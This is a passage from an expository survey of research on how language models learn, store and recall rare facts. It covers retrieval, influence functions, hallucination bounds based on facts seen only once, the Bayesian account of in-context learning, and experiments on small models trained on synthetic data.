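Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were even more pessimistic about how much increasing model size helps. They made PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from database entries, and used the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as an easy substitute for corpus counts. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that larger models mainly remember more popular facts.

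The two results conflict less than they seem to. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in model size, going from 6 to 20 billion parameters should add only about half that amount. A rise from 15% to 16% to 19% could be the same trend as in the BLOOM models, but with a smaller slope. Some of those correct answers may also be guesses, since a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality.

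### Looking up the fact instead

Another remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, so the model can read the fact instead of remembering it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right passage from Wikipedia, accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. The trend also reversed, and the models did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as people had. This suggests that the models had struggled to recall the facts, not to understand the questions.

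A real search program sometimes finds the wrong passage, so the team also tried BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. They added its three top-ranked passages to the prompt. Accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most on questions about rare facts, although BM25 was slightly worse at finding passages about those facts.

Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search program outperformed a much larger GPT-3 model without one on questions about the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, though, a misleading retrieved passage could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers therefore retrieved text only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

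### Common and rare numbers

Frequency can also matter for tasks that seem to require a method more than a memory. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, whose training corpus is public, on sums such as "What is 24 times 18?" They counted how often the first number appeared in the corpus and defined the performance gap as

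Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points. It did far better at addition, with 88.2% accuracy and a gap of 16.8 points. On the easiest task, converting decades to years by adding a zero, accuracy reached 100% with 16 demonstrations and the gap disappeared.

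Even the least frequent of these numbers appeared millions of times, so calling such a question out-of-distribution would stretch the term. The full problem may still be rare, even if its numbers aren't. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and an obvious alternative explanation is that the most common numbers probably include small and round ones, which are also easier to multiply.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

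These early studies treated a wrong answer as a sign that the model had not learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to produce when asked. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles and tested 13 models on it.

The researchers could not inspect the weights of commercial models, so they defined both ideas by how the models behave. A model answers each prompt eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct.

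- **Encoding:** The model sees the text of the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. It must either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of these two tests without thinking.
- **Recall:** The model sees only a question. It gets two wordings of a direct question, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two of the reverse question, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model must pass all four.

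By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Model size affected encoding more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the share encoded but not recalled grew.

Calderon and colleagues used page views to compare rare facts (from the least viewed 20% of pages) with popular ones (from the most viewed 20%). The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

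| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | about 83% | about 96% |

Thinking added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. This is surprising because recalling where a band first played involves no calculation or chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps a model find facts it has stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. They acknowledge that inference from related facts could explain part of this difference.

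The definitions of encoding and recall widen the measured gap between them. Encoding requires passing one of two tests with a long cue, while recall requires passing all four tests without it, which is much harder. If a model passed each recall question 90% of the time, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. The results are surely correlated, so requiring all four lowers the pass rate by less than this.

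This can't explain why rare facts do worse than popular ones, because the same tests apply to both. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between rare and popular facts was much larger for recall than for encoding in percentage points (21 against 5), but smaller as a ratio. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% against 0.5%), and about 2.3 times as likely to be encoded but not recalled (about 35% against 15%). Rarity still affects storage, even though most of the remaining errors are failures of recall.

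### Whether the forecast still stands

The forecast of a quadrillion parameters looks too pessimistic for facts that Wikipedia covers. Kandpal and colleagues based it on Natural Questions, whose answers also come from Wikipedia, so the two studies cover similar material. Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but the models are very unlikely to have close to a quadrillion parameters. The largest model with published weights in a 2026 comparison had 1.6 trillion, and a quadrillion is 625 times that.

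Still, one study counts documents and the other counts page views. A fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's corpus may also have many more in a newer corpus. The forecast held the training method fixed and did not account for models thinking before they answer.

Model size still matters a great deal for more obscure facts. Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The harder ones ask for facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a computer scientist. Across 93 models with published weights, accuracy again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size. Even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name the field and one real work or affiliation of a researcher with 10 to 50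 citations.

Li argues that better training can compress skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not arbitrary facts. For example, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits to store, and it can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned. According to earlier work, a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

The trend is strong partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removed ambiguous questions, but also some that contradicted the trend. The benchmark also doesn't separately test whether a model has stored a fact, so the models may have stored some of the missing facts but be unable to recall them.

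Li's analysis also gives a reason to distrust the original straight line. At any one level of obscurity, accuracy should follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Averaging the curves for several levels gives a nearly straight line. But a line fitted only to the slow early part of one curve would greatly overestimate the model size needed. The BLOOM models may have been in that early part for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

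Much of the long tail is not in Wikipedia, or not in English. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes in it languages with little text online, local customs, specialist practice and poorly digitized history. The paper cites a medical study in which models with published weights failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. Retrieval may not fix such failures, because the prompt already contained the evidence about the patient, and predicting the disease still required knowledge of how to interpret it. Nobody has yet measured encoding and recall separately for this kind of knowledge.

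### Tracing an answer to particular documents

Counting requires researchers to decide in advance which documents are relevant. Influence functions instead estimate which documents actually affected an answer. The ideal experiment would remove one document, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes, but this would take a training run for every document. The approximation is

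influence of document z on answer a = ∇L(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The gradients ∇L(a) and ∇L(z) describe how the losses on the answer a and the document z change with each weight. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the overall training loss changes as the weights change. The score is high when adjusting the weights to fit the document would also make the answer more likely.

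Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare facts with reasoning. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers, and looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

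| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often explained a method. With the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included code or formulas for computing a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which was not generally true of factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combined general procedures from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers.

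Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, and that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample included some answers to the intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, and these had little influence. They also chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80%, so the result may not apply to problems that models find hard. This makes it compatible with the earlier finding on number frequency, since a model can learn a general method and still carry it out less reliably with uncommon numbers.

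Model size also seems to affect factual recall and reasoning differently. *Understanding Large Language Models from Pretraining Data Distribution* (Wang, 2025) estimates the probability of an answer from how often its phrases appear alongside those of the question in the training corpus. Larger models were more accurate on both TriviaQA and the exam benchmark MMLU, but their probabilities followed these estimates more closely on TriviaQA and less closely on MMLU. They seem to get better at facts by matching the corpus more closely, and better at exam questions in some other way.

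On rare inputs, however, models may fall back on memorized text even when they should reason. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how much the steps in a model's reasoning appeared to come from memorization. In applied mathematics, the average score was 0.43 on ordinary problems and 0.48 on long-tail ones. Across the tasks tested, correct answers had higher scores than wrong answers on ordinary problems (0.39 against 0.36) but lower scores on long-tail problems (0.44 against 0.47). The differences are small, but they suggest that memorization helps on familiar problems and hurts on unfamiliar ones.

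The reliability of influence scores is still uncertain. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them by training small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or type of grammar. This showed which sentences the model had learned from, so they could check whether the scores identified them. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain that fact or type of grammar. The result supports using influence scores to compare broad types of document, as Ruis and colleagues mostly did, more than using them to find the source of a single answer.

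### Rare examples and scientific discovery

Rare items in a training set may also help a model produce things that are not in it. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) start from a theorem that links facts appearing only once in training to false statements. They argue that these facts should also predict discoveries, because discoveries and falsehoods are both statements the model has not seen.

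They tested this by fine-tuning two models with published weights to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. In each training set, they controlled the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. For example, water and hydrogen peroxide both combine hydrogen and oxygen, so neither counts toward that share in a set containing both. A proposed formula counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the one recorded in the database.

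Models made more discoveries when their training sets had more one-off combinations. A similar experiment on edits to DNA sequences gave the same result. But when the team tested one of the models on unseen materials from the November 2024 database, false proposals rose along with discoveries. Training that model on the same examples three or five times also removed the benefit and made its confidence less accurate.

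A training set with more one-off combinations usually has more variety too. To separate the two effects, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations. Discoveries still increased with the share of one-off examples. The control is incomplete because, with both totals fixed, adding one-offs makes the other combinations repeat more often. Each combination appears twice when there are no one-offs, but when 40% of the examples are one-offs, the remaining 1,000 combinations appear six times each. The experiments changed only fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether rare facts in a pretraining corpus have the same effect.

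## What theorems say about rare facts and about prompts

Models do badly on facts that are rare in their training data. Counting how often facts appear doesn't show whether this is unavoidable, but some theorems address that question under simplifying assumptions. Other theoretical work treats a prompt as evidence about which task the user wants, and predicts which distribution shifts a prompt can fix.

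### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose we draw ten statements at random from a huge collection of text, each stating one fact. Fact A comes up four times, B twice, and C, D, E and F once each. We want to know how likely the next statement is to contain a fact other than these six.

The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It can be explained by setting aside each of the ten statements in turn and checking whether the other nine contain the same fact. They do for A and B, but not for C, D, E or F, which each appear in only one statement. That makes four statements out of ten, so the Good-Turing estimate is 40%.

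In symbols, let n be the sample size, N₁ the number of facts seen exactly once, and p_i the probability of drawing fact i. The missing mass is the total probability of all the facts that the sample lacks. After n − 1 draws, its expected value is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

because each fact counts only if every draw missed it. The expected number of facts seen exactly once in n draws is

Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

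because any of the n draws could produce the fact while the others miss it. Dividing the second sum by n gives the first. The share of the sample seen once, N₁/n, therefore estimates the chance that the next draw is new.

The typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the estimate is crude with ten statements and good with millions. It requires independent draws, but web pages often contain text copied from other pages. When developers remove the copies, a fact that appeared on many identical pages can look as if it appeared only once.

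### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to bound how often a model hallucinates, meaning that it generates plausible but false statements. Their simplest result makes these assumptions:

- **Ideal data:** Every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes.
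- **Arbitrary facts:** The facts follow no pattern, like who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday. The training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier to be true, or more common, than another.
- **Sparse truth:** False statements greatly outnumber true ones.

The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model, we group the statements that it generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the average probability of each group's statements in real text matches the model's. With a probability of at least 99%, a model that generates statements without a prompt then satisfies

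hallucination rate ≥ N₁/n − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, which is roughly N₁/n. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

For example, suppose that 20% of a million training statements give a fact that appears only once, that there are 100,000 false statements for each true one, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The lower bound on the hallucination rate is then 20% − 0.3% − 0.7% = 19%. The same assumptions can't give a much higher bound, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most N₁/n. This model usually repeats a training fact and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

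### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The 2024 bound is weak for some ordinary facts, such as birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term would be 300/364, or 82%, and the bound would usually be uninformative. It also does not account for prompts or the option of declining to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. In their model, each question has one correct answer, which comes at random from a set of possible answers and is independent of every other answer. A training example contains a question followed by either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. If s is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples N, then with a probability of at least 99%

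error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, so in the ten-statement sample it would be 4 out of 10, even though 4 of the 6 distinct facts are singletons.

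The proof compares generating answers with checking them. It uses a list in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors. We can sort this list with any language model by labeling an answer valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least twice the share it sorts wrongly, minus small corrections. No method can reliably recognize the correct answer to an arbitrary question that the training data never answered, so the model also makes mistakes when it generates such answers.

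A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. One that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. If the training text answers 80% of the questions, its δ is 0.8, and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if multiplying all of a model's higher probabilities by some factor would bring them closer to the text, doing so would also lower the loss. The theorem therefore applies to base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but this usually makes it less well calibrated.

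Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

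### Facts that the argument does not reach

The argument depends on unseen truths looking just like unseen falsehoods, which isn't the case for facts that follow from a rule. The statement "572 < 120523" may appear in no training document, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that it's true and that "572 > 120523" is false. There is no statistical reason for such a model to get this wrong, though it may still make mistakes if it learned the rule badly.

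Many facts are partly predictable. If someone eats the same lunch at the same place every day, you can guess what they will eat next Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern.

The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear more than once in the training data. Citations to most published papers appear in several places, so few should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala infer that invented citations probably have some other cause, such as a model having too little capacity to store everything it encounters. The same applies to the low accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues measured on questions with about ten relevant documents. More than one of those documents probably states the answer, so the singleton theorems don't imply an error, and the failures probably come from how the model learns, stores or recalls the fact.

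These theorems involve no distribution shift, because the model is tested on the same distribution that produced its training data. The missing facts are in that distribution's support but weren't in the training sample. Rare events, He's first candidate, can therefore cause errors even without a shift. Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution prompts and falsehoods copied from the training text as separate sources of error.

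### Whether giving up calibration would help

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. They define its innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. They keep the assumptions that true statements are scarce and that unseen ones are equally likely to be true, but they drop calibration. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen statements. For any δ between K/U and 1 (here δ is a chance of failure, not miscalibration), with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

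hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/(δU))

If there are a million possible truths and a billion unseen statements, a model with an innovation rate of 30% has a 95% chance of hallucinating at a rate of at least 29.4%.

The size of the training set doesn't appear in this bound. Under the same assumptions, the 2024 result had an error term that grew with corpus size, which left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala could remove that term only by also assuming that unseen statements have equal expected frequency. Das and Srivastava show that more data helps only if it lowers the innovation rate. Within this framework, a model is guaranteed not to hallucinate only if it never generates anything new.

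They also prove that, with a higher probability of 1 − K/U, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. A model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. The guaranteed rate is tiny in practice, about 0.00003% in the example above.

The result is less surprising than it sounds because its assumptions already make almost every unseen statement false. Real models can do better when the subject has structure, as Uzunoglu and colleagues' models did with chemical formulas. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had judges decide whether each new output could be a review. The rates of innovation and hallucination were close, but Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this may not hold for modern language models.

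### A prompt as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning selects a task the model already learned in pretraining. In their account, each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that shapes its text, and the model has to infer that concept to predict the next word. A biography, for example, often moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" gives the model evidence of the same pattern, which makes "Polish" a likely continuation.

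If we call the concepts tasks, the model's prediction is an average over them:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) · p(task)

The last factor, the prior, is how common the task was in pretraining. The model doesn't have to carry out this calculation explicitly. Zhao explains that training to predict text from many tasks can build an approximation of the rule into the weights, which the model then reuses for each prompt.

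Suppose there are only two possible tasks, the one the user intends and a rival, and the prior odds are 1000 to 1 against the intended task. Each demonstration is four times as likely under the intended task as under the rival, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the intended task by four. The intended task gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the rival gives it 10% of the time.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the intended task | Probability of the intended task | Chance of the right answer |
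|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 to 16 | 6% | 15% |
| 5 | About even | 51% | 53% |
| 7 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 | About 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 95% |

The first three demonstrations barely help, and the next few make most of the difference. In this account, each demonstration multiplies the odds by four, so even a task with prior odds of a million to one against it needs only ten to reach even odds. Ambiguous demonstrations help much less. If each one favored the intended task by a factor of only 1.1, it would take 73 to reach even odds from 1000 to 1 against. If the task's prior probability is zero, it stays zero however many demonstrations the prompt includes.

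### When demonstrations are enough

A prompt can be unusual text even when its task is familiar. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of demonstrations is unlikely under the pretraining distribution. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still find the task if each demonstration provides more evidence than these unnatural joins could obscure:

evidence per demonstration > error from starting an example + error from the separator

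As the number of demonstrations grows, the prediction then becomes as accurate as possible for that task. In the worked example, if each join could cancel a factor of two, each demonstration would favor the intended task by only a factor of two, and reaching even odds would take ten demonstrations instead of five. Longer demonstrations help because both the inputs and the answers provide evidence about the task.

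The proof assumes that pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple systems that move between unseen states and produce a token at each step. It also assumes that the model has learned this mixture perfectly and that the intended task is part of the mixture.

A short prompt would leave the task uncertain even for a perfectly pretrained model. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the expected error into the model's gap from the best Bayesian predictor and a remainder due to uncertainty about the task. Better pretraining can reduce only the gap, while a longer context reduces the remainder.

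One instruction can provide as much evidence as many demonstrations if it reliably describes the right task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies a task in which the model must infer five hidden numbers from noisy examples. A description gives an approximate value for each number. When the description is always about the right task and its typical error is 0.1, it is worth about 106 demonstrations to an ideal Bayesian predictor. If there is a 10% chance that it describes an unrelated task, it is worth fewer than five, however precise it is. After 100 demonstrations, which help show whether the description applies, the same unreliable description is worth another 83.5.

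The language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested underused very precise descriptions when they answered without thinking. With thinking, most came close to the ideal predictor.

### Which shifts a prompt can fix

On this account, a prompt can correct for an in-support shift at the level of tasks, meaning a change in how common each task is. If pretraining included the intended task but the model usually performs a more common one, demonstrations or instructions can make the intended task the more likely of the two.

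A prompt cannot improve what the model learned about the chosen task. In the earlier example of a false belief, an encyclopedia-style prompt raised the probability of the right answer to 75%. Making the style clearer can't raise it further, because a quarter of the documents in that style are wrong. If every kind of document repeated the same falsehood, changing the style would not help.

Missing facts are similar. A prompt can make it certain that the user is asking for someone's birthday, but the model must still have learned the date. Retrieval removes this requirement by putting the date in the prompt.

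It's harder to say which tasks have a prior of zero. Xie and colleagues found that small models trained on five concepts could not learn unfamiliar ones from demonstrations. But *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes other work in which transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors and still generalized to kinds of function absent from pretraining. This may be because models can combine familiar parts into a new task. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned operations such as copying or reordering could apply them to new subject matter. A task missing from the training text would then still have a prior above zero.

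### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

This flexibility makes the account hard to test. Nobody can list all the tasks in a web-scale corpus or measure their priors, so a defender can explain many results after the fact by choosing a suitable prior. The account makes firmer predictions when researchers control the mixture of training tasks or when a test is valid under any reasonable prior.

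Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test of the latter kind. Suppose a model sees whether each of 50 patients recovered, then predicts the result for another patient, either immediately or after making up results for 25 more patients. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's answer should be the same on average either way, because the invented patients add no information.

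Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Given 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but acknowledged that their small synthetic datasets differ from ordinary language tasks.

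In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, but argue that the deviations may worsen predictions only slightly. They compared two Qwen2.5 models with an ideal Bayesian predictor at predicting the next item in a random sequence of 256 zeros and ones. After a small adjustment to prevent probabilities near zero, the models' loss was 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the ideal predictor's. For scale, a fair coin flip carries one bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially after only a few examples. Predicting from frequencies alone would give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared.

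This reply is strongest for simple counting. When the smaller model had to infer a numerical relationship from 100 examples, its extra loss was 0.13 bits with one input variable and 0.32 with two. Order can also matter much more for accuracy. In the small models that Xie and colleagues trained, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The Bayesian account may therefore describe a model's average behavior well without predicting its response to a particular prompt.

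Another objection is that models often update their stated beliefs badly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to revise explicit probabilities as evidence arrived, including in invented worlds with new protein classes and randomly chosen probabilities. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without thinking, but came close to the correct answer when they could think and run code, even in cases with no exact formula.

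Neither result settles how in-context learning works. Xie and colleagues' account is about the probabilities a model gives to the next token, which can be approximately Bayesian even if the model is bad at reporting probabilities in words. And a model that applies Bayes' rule correctly in its thinking may just be doing a calculation it learned from textbooks.

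## Training small models on data whose distribution is known

Researchers who train small models on data they made themselves can be sure what is new to those models. The data is less realistic, though, since most of these models learn from invented biographies, handwritten characters or lists of numbers instead of ordinary text.

### Estimating the probability of rare sentences

No one knows the true probability of an English sentence, so no one can check a language model's estimate of it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by using one model as the language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this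 language, and for 500,000 other sentences they measured

error(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_true(x)

A negative error means that the new model underestimates the sentence.

The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error was largest for the rarest ones. The error almost vanished on training sentences, both rare and common, after about five passes through the data, but it never did on unseen sentences. More data helped at first, but the improvement had leveled off by 30 million training sentences.

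With this measure, the average error on sentences drawn from the true language is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other, so some underestimation is inevitable in practice. The pattern of errors across rare and common sentences is more informative than the average, but sentence length partly explains it, because rare sentences tend to be longer and errors add up from one token to the next.

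At least some of the missing probability went to nonsense. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and a model trained on 30 million sentences overestimated the probability of the heavily scrambled results. The model therefore gave too little probability to unusual but well-formed sentences and too much to gibberish. This is a problem for detectors that flag text as out-of-distribution when a language model gives it low probability, because the estimates are least accurate where detection most depends on them.

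LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than English. But the GPT-2 models had the same design as the model that generated that language, which should have made the language easier to learn.

### Varying the share of facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton bound, which predicts more hallucination when more of the training facts appear only once. They took facts about films from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the share of facts that appeared once by repeating some facts more than others.

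A bigram model chooses each item based only on the one before it, so it can start with the cast of one film and end with the director of another. In the bigram models trained for this experiment, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. The 50% rate is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

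The pair also fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and again found more hallucination when more facts appeared only once. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so this part of the study concerns learning new facts during fine-tuning.

In one dataset Miao and Kearns used, about 28% of the facts appeared only once. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, the hallucination rate of the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%. They suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it generates fewer of the statements it is unsure about.

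With the repetition, the model's accuracy at completing prompts about the biographies stayed roughly level, while without it accuracy kept slowly improving. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, a difference that is hard to explain. The effects of repetition vary so much between these two families of small models that there is little basis for predicting what it would do in a large one.

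### How many exposures it takes to store a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store when each fact appears a known number of times. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace, and turned these into short biographies. They counted each time a fact appeared during training, in any wording, as one exposure.

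GPT-2 models of many sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures and about 1 bit after 100. Each invented person's attributes take about 47.6 bits to specify, so, ignoring names, a model with 100 million parameters could store the attributes of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures and about 2.1 million after 100.

These figures come from training text that contained only biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity for useful facts after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even after 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the junk. How well a model stores a rare fact therefore depends on the rest of the corpus too, which may help explain why the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested did so badly on questions with about ten relevant documents.

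Allen-Zhu and Li recovered most of the loss by putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, which reduced the factor of 20 to 2. In a real corpus, a web address could serve the same purpose, since a model could learn on its own that pages from an encyclopedia are worth remembering.

The model's architecture mattered mainly for the rarer facts. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models without feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored about as much as models with them. After 100 exposures, removing these layers reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5. Models built like LLaMA or Mistral also matched GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did.

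Variety of wording in the training data matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier finding that models trained on a single version of each biography could memorize it word for word but answer almost no questions about it. So a fact can be stored but hard to recall, even if it appears many times in training.

### Rare items and learning from the prompt

Rare items may also partly explain why models can learn from a prompt at all. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image whose label the model had to predict.

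A character's label never changed during training, so a model could succeed by memorizing all the labels. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call "bursty", the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy its label from the context. Both strategies give the right answer on these sequences, so what the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

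Two tests distinguished the strategies. One used characters absent from training and gave them arbitrary labels, so the model had to use the context. The other used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, so the model had to rely on memory.

Models learned to use the context only when the data were bursty and included many rare characters. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memory. Every character was equally common in these experiments, and no model did well on both tests. Some models that had learned to use the context came to rely more on memory as training continued.

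Chan and colleagues then made some characters more common than others. They set the frequency of the r-th most common character in proportion to

1 / r^α

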